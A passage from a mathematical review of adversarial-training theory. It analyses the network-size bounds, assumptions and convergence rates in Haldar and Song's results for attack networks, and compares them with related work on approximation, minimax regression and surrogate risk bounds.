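Stopping after five tents leaves an error of at most 0.00025. More accuracy normally requires more layers, but Petersen and Voigtlaender found a version of the construction that keeps the number of layers fixed and puts more weights in each instead. This is why the depth in the theorem does not depend on ε.

For the fifth step, Nakada and Imaizumi first add a constant to h, so that it lies between 1 and 2M + 1. For each cube and each coordinate i, they define a window tᵢ that equals 1 across the cube and falls to 0 at a distance of γ/2 from it. If p is the value of the cube's polynomial, they compute

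(2M + 2) · σ( t₁ + … + t_D + p/(2M + 2) − D )

Inside the cube, every window equals 1, so the result is exactly p. Just outside, the result is at most p. Further out, at least one window equals 0, so the result is 0.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so adding all the results would count some points twice. Nakada and Imaizumi sort the cubes into groups, with the cubes in each group at least γ apart. They add the results within each group and take the largest total over all groups. At a data point x, the cube that contains x gives an accurate value. Any other nonzero result comes from a nearby cube and is no higher than a polynomial that is also accurate at x, so the largest total is accurate too.

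Taking the maximum solves a problem in Petersen and Voigtlaender's method, whose windows are wrong in thin layers along the edges of the cubes. Those layers have little volume, so they hardly affect an average over the whole space, but data on a curve or surface could lie mostly inside them. Haldar and Song face the same difficulty again when they estimate the probability of the discarded cubes.

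### The exponents in numbers

For ε = 0.1, and with all constants set to 1, the theorem gives these orders of magnitude:

| Data dimension d | Smoothness ω | Nonzero weights | Probability of failure region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 100,000 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1 | 10^20 | 0.1 |
| 26 (an estimate for CIFAR-10) | 1 | 10^26 | 0.1 |

At d = 20 and ω = 1, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about a million.

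Here ε is an error in the perturbation itself, so the error bound is informative only if ε is well below the budget δ. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a network that always outputs zero is already within 0.031 of the ideal attack in every coordinate. The weight count depends on the ratio of ε to M, so the table is better read as describing an error of a tenth of M.

The constants are also enormous. Nakada and Imaizumi give them explicitly for functions without jumps. For D = 3, d = 2 and ω = 1, with M and the constant in the cube count both set to 1, their bound on the leading factor is about 7 × 10^12. The theorem then guarantees success with about 7 × 10^14 weights, compared with 100 in the table. This is an upper bound from one construction, and much smaller networks may be enough.

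The second row of the table shows that, oddly, the theorem leaves a larger failure region when the pieces are smoother. A smoother function allows larger cubes for the same accuracy, so the discarded cubes are larger too. At ε = 0.01, the cubes have sides of about 0.01 for ω = 1 and 0.1 for ω = 2. If the network size is fixed instead of the accuracy, the cubes and the failure region are the same size in both cases, and smoothness only reduces the error outside that region.

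For some attacks, the failure region is therefore the main reason the network must be large. Reducing its probability to 1% takes about 100^d weights, or 10^20 for d = 10, however smooth the pieces are. For a ReLU model under an ℓ∞ budget, a degree-1 Taylor polynomial can match the ideal attack exactly within each piece, so only the jumps between pieces are hard to approximate.

### Probability is not volume

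Haldar and Song bound the probability of the discarded cubes by their total volume. They argue that a boundary has at most D − 1 dimensions, so it meets about γ^(−(D−1)) cubes. Each cube has volume γ^D, so the total volume is of order γ.

Volume bounds probability in this way if the data have a bounded density on the D-dimensional space. But such data fill a positive volume, so their Minkowski dimension is D. The argument therefore works only when d = D, and in that case the theorem offers no saving from low-dimensional data.

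Suppose, for example, that all the data lie on a line segment in a square, and that a jump runs along the same segment. The discarded cubes then have a total volume of about γ but contain all the data. A network might still do well, because h could be constant along the segment.

The theorem can also fail outright, as another example shows (neither example is from the paper). Let h(x) = sign(x − 0.5), and suppose the data are so concentrated near 0.5 that the probability of lying within r of it is proportional to 1/ln(1/r) for small r. The theorem's network has a fixed depth, and its width and weights grow as powers of 1/ε, so its slope is at most some power of 1/ε and its ramp is at least as wide as some power of ε. The failure region therefore has probability at least of order 1/ln(1/ε), which is larger than any positive power of ε once ε is small enough.

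To repair the argument, it is enough to assume that the probability of an input lying within r of a jump is at most C·r, for some constant C. Every discarded cube lies within γ of a jump, so the failure region has probability at most C·γ. This doesn't require the data to have a density, and we don't have to count cubes. The condition holds if the data lie on a smooth curve that crosses the jump surface at an angle. It fails if the curve only touches the surface, because the probability of being within r of the surface is then of order √r. The probability of the failure region then grows to order ε^(1/(2ω)), which for ω = 1 and ε = 0.01 is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

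Without any such condition, steeper ramps still improve the approximation, but not at a guaranteed rate. A lemma in *A Unified DeepONet Framework for Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) uses soft-edged cubes to approximate functions that are constant on each cube of a grid, for any finite measure on the inputs.

### Other repairs

The definition of a piecewise Hölder function in Haldar and Song is too broad because it allows any division into pieces. If every point were its own piece, every function would qualify, since any function is trivially smooth on a single point, and no theorem could guarantee a good approximation to every function. Haldar and Song's claim that the boundaries have at most D − 1 dimensions would also be false. The condition on the probability near the jumps excludes this case, because every input would lie on a boundary. The same constant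 M must also apply to all the pieces.

Three smaller faults have simple remedies:

- The proof covers the whole input space with cubes, which takes about γ^(−D) of them. Covering only the data, as Nakada and Imaizumi do, restores the exponent d.
- The cubes need not form a regular grid, so two kept cubes on opposite sides of a jump may be less than γ/2 apart. The window of one then reaches into the other, and the maximum can select a value from the wrong piece. In a regular grid, any two kept cubes either touch, and so belong to the same piece, or are at least γ apart.
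- If the attack's coordinates have different exponents, the proof uses the smallest one for the failure region, although the smoothest coordinate has the largest cubes. Using the smallest cubes for every coordinate fixes this without changing the order of the network's size.

Some constants in the proof grow exponentially with D. The count of discarded cubes includes a factor of 2^D · 4^D, which exceeds a billion for D = 10. Multiplied by γ, this factor gives a probability bound that is below 1 only if the cubes' sides are shorter than a billionth. The condition on the probability near the jumps removes this factor.

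The network's size has a similar problem. Nakada and Imaizumi describe their constants as polynomial in D, but they sort the cubes into as many as 5^D groups, and in their appendix the network that finds the maximum has up to 42 × 5^D weights. For MNIST, 5^D is about 10^548. They can ignore this term in the limit because it does not grow as ε shrinks, but with d = 30 and ω = 1, ε^(−30) exceeds 10^548 only when ε is below about 10^(−18). Dropping the empty groups avoids the problem, since there can't be more occupied groups than cubes, but the depth then grows with the logarithm of the number of cubes. Their bound on the depth for MNIST is already impractical, at more than 4,700 layers.

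Newer constructions avoid some of these drawbacks for functions without jumps. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) relies on a ReLU theorem whose error bound has a constant polynomial in the input dimension. *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds* (2025) uses powers of ReLU instead of ReLU and achieves the usual exponent on smooth surfaces with weights that don't grow as the error shrinks.

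### Using the shape of the jumps

Small cubes are an inefficient way to follow a smooth boundary. Petersen and Voigtlaender use the smoothness of the boundary as well as that of the pieces. They consider data that fill all d dimensions and jumps along surfaces that are graphs of Hölder functions with exponent β. They measure average error with the L^p norm, the p-th root of the integral of |error|^p. Their networks have a fixed depth and need on the order of ε^(−p(d−1)/β) weights to reduce this error to ε.

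Let v be the volume in which the network is badly wrong. Their result corresponds to about v^(−(d−1)/β) weights, while the cube method needs about v^(−d). For d = 10 and v = 0.01, the cube method needs about 10^20 weights, compared with about 10^9 under their result for boundaries with β = 2.

This exponent is provably nearly the best possible. If each weight uses a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), some functions in the class need at least ε^(−p(d−1)/β) weights, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. This holds for almost any activation function. A better architecture therefore does not remove the exponential dependence on dimension in the worst case.

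*Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) proves a related result for piecewise smooth functions on finitely many disjoint regions. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets that excludes wildly irregular shapes. The standard example is the family of sets defined by polynomial inequalities. The ideal attack on a ReLU regressor with squared error can have pieces of this kind, so this setting suits it better than arbitrary partitions do. The number of pieces still matters because each one adds boundaries.

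Another approach is to give the network units whose output can jump. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) adds jump parameters to ReLU networks, which can then approximate piecewise smooth functions almost everywhere. However, the jumps must lie on boundaries specified in advance, and for an attack network the main unknown is where those boundaries are. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) finds that networks made entirely of step functions approximate smooth functions less well than deep ReLU networks of the same depth and width. A step function also has zero slope away from its jump, so ordinary gradient training provides no information about where to move the jump.

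### Depth and simpler attacks

Very deep networks can improve on the exponent d/ω. For Hölder functions on sets of low Minkowski dimension, *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) gives networks of width N and depth L with N²L² of order ε^(−d/ω). For d = 20, ω = 1 and ε = 0.1, NL is about 10^10, so a narrow network could have roughly 10^10 weights instead of 10^20, but would need about 10^10 layers. The result also covers data that lie near, but not exactly on, a low-dimensional set, as noisy images might.

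These are all bounds for the hardest function in a class, and a particular attack may be far simpler. For example, the ideal attack on a linear regression model under an ℓ∞ budget depends on the input and label only through the number β·x − y, where β is the model's weight vector. Two hidden units can turn this number into a ramp, which the output layer multiplies by δ or −δ for each coordinate. For 3,072 coordinates, this takes about 15,000 weights, whatever the dimension of the data.

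Petersen and Voigtlaender prove a more general result of this kind. If a function first maps the input smoothly to k features and then applies a piecewise smooth rule to them, the exponent depends on k and not on the number of inputs. Only experiments can show whether the ideal attacks on image classifiers reduce to a few features in this way. One reason to doubt that they do is that a ReLU model can have an enormous number of pieces.

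### Finding the network and keeping it accurate

Theorem 3.1 proves that a good network exists for one fixed model, but it gives no method for finding that network. The construction uses the Taylor polynomials of the ideal attack, which are unavailable during training. Gradient steps can stop at a poor solution even when the network is large enough to represent a better one.

Nakada and Imaizumi tested whether trained networks benefit from low-dimensional data. They fitted four-layer networks to noisy values of a known function at up to 1,000 points on spheres of various dimensions d in a space with D = 128. The error was lower for smaller d, and it fell faster with more data for d = 4 and 16 than for d = 64 and 100. This supports the role of d, but their networks learned from noisy versions of the correct answers, while an attack network learns only from the model's loss.

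Haldar and Song plotted the perturbations that trained attack networks produce on two-dimensional data. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbations looked much like the gradient of the loss, which Haldar and Song take as support for the theorem. Their attack network has about 17,000 weights and biases for two classes. They used only this one design, so the plots do not show how the error changes with network size.

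During adversarial training, even a small update to the model can change the ideal attack abruptly. Suppose a linear model predicts 0.01x, with y = 1, x = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The worst perturbation is −0.1. If an update changes the prediction to −0.01x, the worst perturbation becomes +0.1, and the same reversal happens at every input between 0 and 1. The perturbation from an attack network that has not adapted is now wrong by the largest possible amount. At x = 0.3, however, it still causes a loss of 1.004, against a maximum of 1.008.

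Networks that achieve the fastest approximation rates have even more difficulty following a changing target. *Riemannian Neural Optimal Transport* (2026) summarises a theorem by Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, in which very deep ReLU networks reach error exponents of up to almost 2ω/d, twice the usual exponent. These faster rates require the weights to depend discontinuously on the function being approximated. A small change in the ideal attack could therefore require completely different weights, which small gradient steps would be unlikely to reach.

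## How fast does the trained model approach the best robust model as data grow?

The approximation theorem shows that a large enough network can imitate the ideal attack on a fixed model. During adversarial training, however, the model is still changing, and the algorithm must fit both the model and the attack network to the same n examples. Haldar and Song's Theorem 4.1 states how quickly the fitted model's robust loss approaches the lowest possible value as n grows, and the rate has the usual form for estimating smooth functions. But some of the theorem's assumptions fail even for linear regression, and correcting them can make the rate much slower.

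### Letting the networks grow with the sample

A network of fixed size can represent only some functions, so more data eventually stop improving it. A very large network can fit the noise in a small sample. Sieve estimation avoids both problems by using a class of networks that grows with the sample size n, but slowly enough for the data to determine the weights.

Let C_n be the class of model networks and Λ_n the class of attack networks for a sample of size n. Write R(f, λ) for the expected loss of a model f under an attack λ, and R_n(f, λ) for the average loss on the sample. Haldar and Song assume that training meets two conditions, which they number (19) and (20):

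R_n(f, λ̂^f) ≥ sup over λ in Λ_n of R_n(f, λ) − η, for every model f

R_n(f̂, λ̂^f̂) ≤ inf over f in C_n of R_n(f, λ̂^f) + η̄

Under condition (19), every model f has a trained attack λ̂^f that comes within η of the most damaging attack network in Λ_n. Under condition (20), the chosen model f̂ performs within η̄ of the best model in C_n when each model faces its own trained attack. The tolerances η and η̄ must shrink faster than the rate in the theorem.

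No algorithm can implement condition (19) directly, because it would have to train a separate attack on each of infinitely many models. In practice, Haldar and Song look for an equilibrium between one model and one attack.

### Metzger's theory of adversarial estimators

The proof uses general theory from Metzger's *Adversarial Estimators* (2022). The paper extends existing convergence rates for estimates that minimise a loss to problems in which one set of parameters lowers the loss while an adversary's parameters raise it. Examples include several older econometric methods and generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces imitation data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data.

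Metzger's general theorem bounds the excess loss by the sum of five terms, up to a constant. Two are the approximation errors of the two classes, two are the tolerances η and η̄, and the last is the estimation error, which comes from having only n examples.

The estimation error depends partly on the size of the classes, measured by their covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. For networks of fixed depth with W nonzero weights, its logarithm is roughly W times log(1/ε), provided the weights grow no faster than a power of n.

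The estimation error also depends on the variance of the difference in loss between two candidate models. If this variance is at most a constant times the expected difference, the error is about W/n for W weights and n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without such a bound, it is about √(W/n). With 1,000 weights and 100,000 examples, the two errors are about 0.01 and 0.1. The bound helps because candidates with nearly equal expected losses then also have nearly equal losses on most examples, so a modest sample is enough to rank them.

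The attack's error must also be small for all models at once, because the trained model depends on the data. Metzger identifies this uniform convergence as the main difficulty in extending the older proofs.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let f₀ be the best robust model in a class C of Hölder functions, and let λ^f be the ideal attack on a model f. Suppose the ideal attacks have smoothness ω on a set of dimension d, and the models have smoothness ω̄ on a set of dimension d̄. Let q be the larger of d/ω and d̄/ω̄.

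Theorem 4.1 gives each network a fixed depth and on the order of n^(q/(q+2)) nonzero weights. For any r above q, it then states that two quantities vanish faster than n^(−2/(2+r)), in probability:

- the excess robust loss, R(f̂, λ^f̂) − R(f₀, λ^f₀)
- the largest attack gap over all models f in C_n, where the attack gap is the robust loss minus the loss under the trained attack, R(f, λ^f) − R(f, λ̂^f)

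The theorem has four numbered assumptions. Here a ≲ b means a is at most a constant times b, and ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over the relevant inputs.

- **A0.** The best model f₀ is in C, and the ideal attack on every model in C belongs to a class Λ of piecewise Hölder functions. The theorem also requires C and Λ to be compact under the maximum norm. This implies that, for any ε, finitely many functions come within ε of every member.
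- **A1.** Small changes in the model or attack cause proportionally small changes in the loss: |L(f, λ) − L(f′, λ′)| ≲ ‖f − f′‖ + ‖λ − λ′‖.
- **A2.** Let Δ be the loss of f under its ideal attack minus the loss of f₀ under its own. Then Var(Δ) ≲ E[Δ] ≲ ‖f − f₀‖².
- **A3.** Let S be the shortfall of an attack λ, meaning the loss of f under its ideal attack minus its loss under λ. For any set A of inputs, Var(S) ≲ E[S] ≲ ‖λ^f − λ‖² + P(x outside A)^(2ω), with the norm taken over A only.

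Metzger had already proved a version of this theorem for neural networks. Haldar and Song's version differs mainly by allowing the attack to be discontinuous, which requires the last term of A3 to cover the failure region.

### Deriving the rate

Consider one function with d/ω = q. By the approximation theorem, a network with W weights has an error of order W^(−1/q). A2 and A3 square this error, so it adds W^(−2/q) to the loss. The estimation error adds about W/n. A larger network reduces the first and increases the second, and their sum is smallest, up to a constant, when they are equal:

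W^(−2/q) = W/n, so W = n^(q/(q+2)) and W/n = n^(−2/(q+2))

The theorem uses an r slightly above q to absorb the logarithms. These are the numbers at the limiting rate, with all constants set to 1 in the last column:

| Ratio q | Exponent 2/(q+2) | Increase in data needed to halve the excess loss | Weights for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 11 times | 2,300 |
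| 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | 19,000 |
| 26 | 0.07 | 16,384 times | 23,000 |

The last row corresponds to one of the dimension estimates for CIFAR-10, with ω = 1.

The larger of the two ratios determines the convergence rate in both results. If the model has a ratio of 5 and the attack a ratio of 20, halving the model's excess loss takes 2,048 times as much data, compared with 11 times if only the model's ratio mattered. An attack that is hard to approximate therefore slows the model's guaranteed convergence.

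Losing the variance conditions would slow convergence less. Balancing W^(−2/q) against √(W/n) gives an excess loss that shrinks as n^(−2/(q+4)), so for q = 5 halving it would take about 23 times the data.

In the theorem, the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, but image classifiers often have far more weights than training images. Haldar and Song's network for the Boston housing data has about 1,700 weights and biases, and the data set has 506 rows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows any constant factor, but the theorem doesn't explain why such large networks work.

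The user must also choose the network size without knowing q. If the true ratio is 5 and the user sizes the networks for 20, the theorem guarantees only the slower rate.

### What a wrong attack costs

The first half of A3 holds if the loss never exceeds some bound B. The ideal attack produces the largest loss at every input, so the shortfall S is never negative. S is also at most B, so Var(S) ≤ E[S²] ≤ B·E[S].

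The second half is much more doubtful because of the term for the failure region. Corollary 3.2 gives this region a probability P of order W^(−1/d). Raising P to the power 2ω gives W^(−2ω/d), the same as the squared approximation error elsewhere. The failure region therefore does not affect the rate, but only because A3 assumes the exponent 2ω. In Metzger's version, the corresponding term is P itself, which does not affect the rate because the region is either empty or has a probability that shrinks as fast as any chosen power of n.

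Linear regression shows why the exponent matters. For the earlier model that predicts 2x, with y = 1, δ = 0.1 and evenly spread inputs, replacing the attack's jump with a ramp 0.02 wide reduces the average loss by about 0.00056. A ramp a tenth as wide reduces it by about 0.00005, so this reduction shrinks in proportion to P. A3 would require it to shrink a hundredfold for ω = 1 and ten-thousandfold for ω = 2. Because this attack is constant on each side of the jump, ω can be arbitrarily large.

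Haldar and Song do not calculate the consequences for the rate, but this can be done. For example, if d = 10 and ω = 2, then q = 5 and their network has on the order of n^(5/7) weights. In this case, the failure region has probability of order n^(−1/14).

| Cost of the failure region | Exponent of the rate | Increase in data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| P⁴, as A3 assumes | 0.29 | 11 times |
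| P², for an attack that jumps in slightly the wrong place | 0.14 | 128 times |
| P, for a wrong attack that costs a fixed amount | 0.07 | 16,384 times |

The middle row applies to an attack that can switch directly from one worst point to another. Close to a tie, the two points have almost equal losses, so choosing the wrong one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the distance from the tie. Averaging this reduction over a region of similar width gives P². A plain ReLU network can't jump, and its reduction is generally the full amount in the last row. The attack networks in Haldar and Song's experiments differ from plain ReLU networks because they rescale an internal vector to a fixed length, so the perturbation can reverse suddenly where this vector passes through zero.

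Changing the network size helps only a little. If the cost is P, balancing W^(−1/10) against W/n gives an exponent of 1/11, or about 0.09. Halving the excess loss then still takes 2,048 times the data. Smooth boundaries help more. When the data fill all ten dimensions and the jump surfaces have smoothness 2, Petersen and Voigtlaender's construction suggests an exponent of about 0.16 at the original network size. All these figures come from upper bounds, so a particular attack may be easier to learn.

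A3 also underestimates the effect of attack error at the edge of the budget, where the ideal attack often lies. At x = 0.3, the worst perturbation is −0.1 and the loss is 0.36. An attack of −0.09 gives a loss of 0.3364, and one of −0.099 gives 0.3576. When the attack's error falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the shortfall in loss also falls about tenfold, from 0.0236 to 0.0024, whereas the squared term in A3 would require a hundredfold drop.

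Under an ℓ∞ budget, slightly enlarging the network's output and then clipping it to the budget fixes this second fault, because every coordinate that should be at the limit then reaches it exactly. For a smooth loss, small errors in the remaining coordinates have only a second-order effect.

### One class for every attack

A0 requires the ideal attacks on all models to lie in one compact class, and linear regression doesn't meet this requirement either. If the model predicts βx and the target is y = 1, the attack jumps from −0.1 to +0.1 at x = 1/β. The jump is at 0.5 for β = 2 and at about 0.49975 for β = 2.001. Between these two points the attacks have opposite signs, so the maximum distance between them is 0.2 even though the models are almost identical. Any two different values of β between 2 and 3 also give attacks 0.2 apart, and a compact class can't contain infinitely many functions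 that are all 0.2 apart.

The problem affects more than linear models. In Theorem 4.1, Λ is the class of all piecewise Hölder attacks within the budget, including attacks that jump by 2δ at any chosen place. Λ is therefore never compact when the budget is positive, so the theorem as stated covers no case of interest.

Compactness is probably not essential to the rate, because the estimation error depends on the covering numbers of the network classes, not on those of Λ. An average distance would suit discontinuous attacks better than the maximum does. In the example, the two attacks are only 0.00005 apart on average when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proof does need an approximation bound that holds with the same constants for every model. This requires the pieces of all the attacks to be equally smooth and the data not to concentrate near any of their jumps.

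Even this would not be enough, because the proof also needs good attacks on every network in C_n, and A0 covers only attacks on the smooth models. The networks in C_n can have weights as large as a power of n, so they can be far steeper than the models in C, and the number of pieces in their ideal attacks can grow rapidly with n.

One fix is to allow only networks f that are within a small distance τ of some smooth model g. Replacing f by g changes each loss by at most a constant K times τ, so the shortfall of any attack on f is at most its shortfall on g plus 2Kτ. An attack network that works well on g therefore also works well on f. Metzger restricts the networks in a similar way to prove a different result, that certain estimates are approximately normally distributed. Ordinary adversarial training does not restrict the networks in this way.

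### When A2 holds

For the squared error, the variance condition in A2 follows from a short argument that is not in the paper. Let a be the largest prediction error that an attacker can cause for f at a given example, and let b be the same quantity for f₀. The worst-case losses are a² and b². The average of the two models has a largest error of at most (a + b)/2. If C is convex, this average also belongs to C, so it can't have a lower robust loss than f₀:

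E[b²] ≤ E[((a + b)/2)²] = E[a²]/2 + E[b²]/2 − E[(a − b)²]/4

The excess loss E[a² − b²] is therefore at least E[(a − b)²]/2. If no error exceeds B, the variance of a² − b² is at most 4B²·E[(a − b)²], which is at most 8B² times the excess loss.

A2 also requires that the excess loss grow only with the square of ‖f − f₀‖, which can fail. Suppose every example has x = 1 and y = 1, the model predicts βx and δ = 0.1. The largest error is |β − 1| + 0.1|β|, so the best choice is β = 1, with a loss of 0.01. Raising β to 1.01 adds 0.0023 to the loss, and raising it to 1.001 adds 0.00022. The growth is linear because the attacker changes direction at β = 1, which puts a kink in the robust loss. Noisy labels usually remove this problem because they put the kinks for different examples at different values of β, so the kinks average out.

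Haldar and Song also state A2 for the maximum over any subset of inputs. If the subset is a single point where f and f₀ agree, A2 forces the excess loss to be zero. Taking the maximum over all inputs the model might receive corrects this.

### Attacked inputs fill more dimensions

Those inputs include the perturbed ones, which raises the dimension d̄ for the model. Suppose the data lie on a line segment in a plane. The attack network receives only unperturbed inputs, so its input set has dimension 1. But an attacker can push an input off the segment in any direction, so the model must be accurate on a strip around the segment, which has dimension 2.

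For CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding set has all 3,072 dimensions. With ω̄ = 1, the limiting exponent would be 2/3,074, and halving the excess loss would take 2^1,537 times as much data. The theorem allows for this by using separate dimensions for the model and the attack, but low-dimensional data alone do not give a fast rate.

The effect appears only at fine scales, because at distances much larger than δ the strip still looks like a line. Convergence may therefore be faster until the required accuracy depends on detail smaller than δ. It could also avoid the slow rate if the best robust model has a simpler structure, for example if the model depends on only a few features.

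### The best possible rate for regression

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, asked how well any method could do, with or without adversarial training. In their setting, y equals g(x) plus noise, where g is an unknown function of smoothness β. The inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, with a density between two positive constants. An attacker moves each new input by up to δ in Euclidean distance, and the error is the expected value of the largest (f̂(x + λ) − g(x))². For the hardest g, the smallest error that any method can achieve is of order

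δ^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The first term does not shrink with more data, because even a perfect estimate of g changes when its input moves. Theorem 4.1 has no such term because it subtracts the loss of the best robust model. The second term equals n^(−2/(2+d/β)), which is Haldar and Song's limiting rate when the model determines q. It is also the best possible rate for ordinary regression, the case δ = 0, so no theorem of this generality could improve on it. For a fixed positive δ, the first term eventually dominates, so Peng and Yang's result does not show how fast the excess robust loss can shrink.

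For β above 1, the attack changes the order of the error only when its size δ exceeds about n^(−β/(2β+d)). With β = 2, d = 10 and constants set to 1, this threshold is 0.1 for ten million examples.

Peng and Yang's method achieves this rate without searching for perturbations. It divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each. The cells normally have sides of about n^(−1/(2β+d)), but if δ is larger than this, the sides grow in proportion to δ. Another version chooses its settings from the data, without knowing β or δ, and loses at most a logarithmic factor. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training can do as well.

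They also show why a small average error does not guarantee robustness. Suppose g is zero and an estimate is correct except at e^n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Those points have zero probability, so the ordinary mean squared error is zero. But an attacker with a budget of e^(−n) can reach one of them from any input. A robust method must therefore control the largest error near each input. Controlling the largest error over the whole cube is only slightly harder, since n/log n replaces n in the best rate for that error.

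### Convergence of the attacks themselves

Theorem 4.1 compares losses, so it does not show that the trained attack approaches the ideal one. Kim and Kwon prove that the attacks converge, but in a different setting. Their classifier can be any measurable rule that assigns probabilities to the classes, and its loss is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the correct class. The attacker is again subject to their smooth penalty on distance instead of a hard limit.

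As the sample grows, some subsequence of the best classifiers for the sample converges at each point, and the corresponding optimal attacks converge as distributions. The limiting classifier and attack form an optimal pair for the true distribution. When the optimal attack is unique, the whole sequence of attacks converges to it. The result covers only optimal attacks on the best classifier, not on every possible model, and neither the classifier nor the attack is a neural network.

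Kim and Kwon also bound the excess risk by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For d of at least 3, the expected excess risk is at most of order n^(−1/d). With d = 10, halving this bound requires 1,024 times as much data. Theorem 4.1 would give the same exponent if the classifier's smoothness were about 0.56, but Kim and Kwon do not assume that the classifier is smooth. If the data are bounded and have a low intrinsic dimension, that dimension can replace d, provided the exponent stays below 1/2.

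Their central limit theorems describe how the lowest robust risk attainable on a sample varies at random. This risk, minus its expected value and multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution if the dual problem has a unique solution. But the expected value can differ from the true risk. With a million examples (n) in ten dimensions (d) and constants set to 1, the random variation is about 0.001, while n^(−1/d) is about 0.25. A confidence interval from this theorem could therefore be narrow but centred on the wrong value. A second theorem removes this bias for a modified problem, in which random noise is added to the inputs before the attack.

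### From excess loss to classification errors

A classifier's users care about its errors, but training minimises a surrogate such as cross-entropy. Under attack, a model can have close to the best surrogate loss and still make many more errors than the best classifier. Suppose all the inputs lie within δ of a central point and the two classes are equally likely everywhere. The lowest possible robust cross-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693, which a model achieves if its score is always 0. A classifier that always chooses the same class has a robust error of 50%.

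Now take a model with a score of 0.01 at the central point and −0.01 everywhere else. An attacker can reach both signs from almost every input, so the robust error is 100%, yet the robust cross-entropy is only 0.698. Moving the scores closer to zero makes the excess loss arbitrarily small without reducing the robust error.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives conditions that rule this out. One requires that, under an optimal attack, one class is more likely than the other by at least a fixed margin at almost every point. Under this condition, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss, so any rate proved for the loss also applies to the error. The example violates the condition because the two classes are equally likely everywhere.

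A simpler bound holds without any condition on the data. Each misclassified example in a two-class problem has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the robust error is at most the robust loss divided by ln 2. For example, a robust loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10%. The bound is useful only when the loss is small, which requires classes that remain well separated under attack.

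## What does an imperfect attack do to the model trained against it?

The convergence theorem requires an attack gap that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. In practice, every attack leaves some gap, and the harm depends less on the gap's size than on how it varies between models. Training can lower the loss by making the model more robust or by changing it so that the attack works badly against it.

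### What the attack gap guarantees

Write R(f) for the robust loss of a model f, and A(f) for its average loss under the attack that training finds for it. The attack gap is G(f) = R(f) − A(f). It is never negative, because no attack can exceed the robust loss. Suppose that f̂ minimises A, and let f\* be the model with the lowest robust loss. Then

R(f̂) = A(f̂) + G(f̂) ≤ A(f\*) + G(f̂) ≤ R(f\*) + G(f̂)

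The first inequality holds because f̂ minimises A, and the second because A never exceeds R. So the trained model's robust loss exceeds the optimum by at most the attack gap at that model. If training only gets within η̄ of the lowest value of A, the bound grows by η̄.

This is weak comfort, because A = R − G. Training minimises the robust loss minus the gap, so a wider gap counts as progress. A one-weight example from Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, a paper on reducing the cost of adversarial training, shows the effect. The unperturbed input is 0, the weight is w, and a perturbation λ gives the loss

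w²/2 − (λ − w)²/(w² + 1)

(Adding a constant would keep this loss positive.) The worst perturbation is λ = w, so the robust loss is w²/2 and the best weight is 0. A useless attack that always returns λ = 0 has a gap of w²/(w² + 1). This gap is zero at the best weight, so testing the attack on the best robust model would not reveal the problem. Training against this attack nevertheless moves w to about 0.64 or −0.64, where the robust loss is 0.207 and the gap is 0.293.

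A large gap can also be harmless, because A and R would have the same minimiser if the gap were the same for every model. In the example, an attack that moves only 30% of the way to the worst point leaves a gap about half as large as the useless attack does, but A is now lowest at w = 0.

### Four sources of the gap

For an attack network, the gap is the sum of four differences. Each is the difference between the average losses that two attacks on the same model f cause over the whole data distribution. Λ is again the set of functions the attack network can compute.

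| Part of the gap | Loss under this attack | Minus loss under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The ideal attack | The best network in Λ |
| Poor generalisation | The best network in Λ | The network in Λ that does most harm on the training sample |
| Incomplete training | The network in Λ that does most harm on the training sample | The network that training reaches if f stays fixed |
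| Lag | The network that training reaches if f stays fixed | The network in use, which training fitted partly to earlier models |

The first two parts can't be negative. The other two can be, since a half-trained network sometimes generalises better than a fully trained one.

The earlier regression example, in which one input had two possible labels, has a capacity gap of 0.16 if the attack network doesn't receive the label. Training the attack network for longer would not reduce this gap. The linear model whose prediction flipped from 0.01x to −0.01x has a lag of 0.004, which a few more updates to the attack network would remove.

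Simple tests can separate the causes of the gap between the attack network and the ideal attack. Freezing the model and continuing to train the attack network shows roughly how much of the gap comes from lag and incomplete training. Comparing the gap on training inputs and new inputs shows how well the network generalises. Running PGD on the same inputs gives a lower bound on the whole gap. PGD searches afresh for each input, so it has no lag and doesn't need to generalise, but its search can be incomplete.

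Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) similarly split inference error into two parts in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder explains data through hidden variables and uses an encoder network to guess which hidden values produced each data point. One part of the error comes from restricting the guesses to a simple family of distributions. The rest, the amortisation gap, comes from using one network for all data points instead of optimising each guess separately. They found the amortisation gap was often the larger part. All four parts in the table belong to an amortisation gap in this sense.

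However, adversarial training tends to widen its gap, whereas training an autoencoder tends to close its own. This is because adversarial training minimises the robust loss minus the gap, while an autoencoder maximises the likelihood of the data minus the gap.

### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training updates the model by computing a perturbation, holding it fixed, and taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A theorem Danskin published in 1966 justifies this when the perturbation exactly maximizes the loss.

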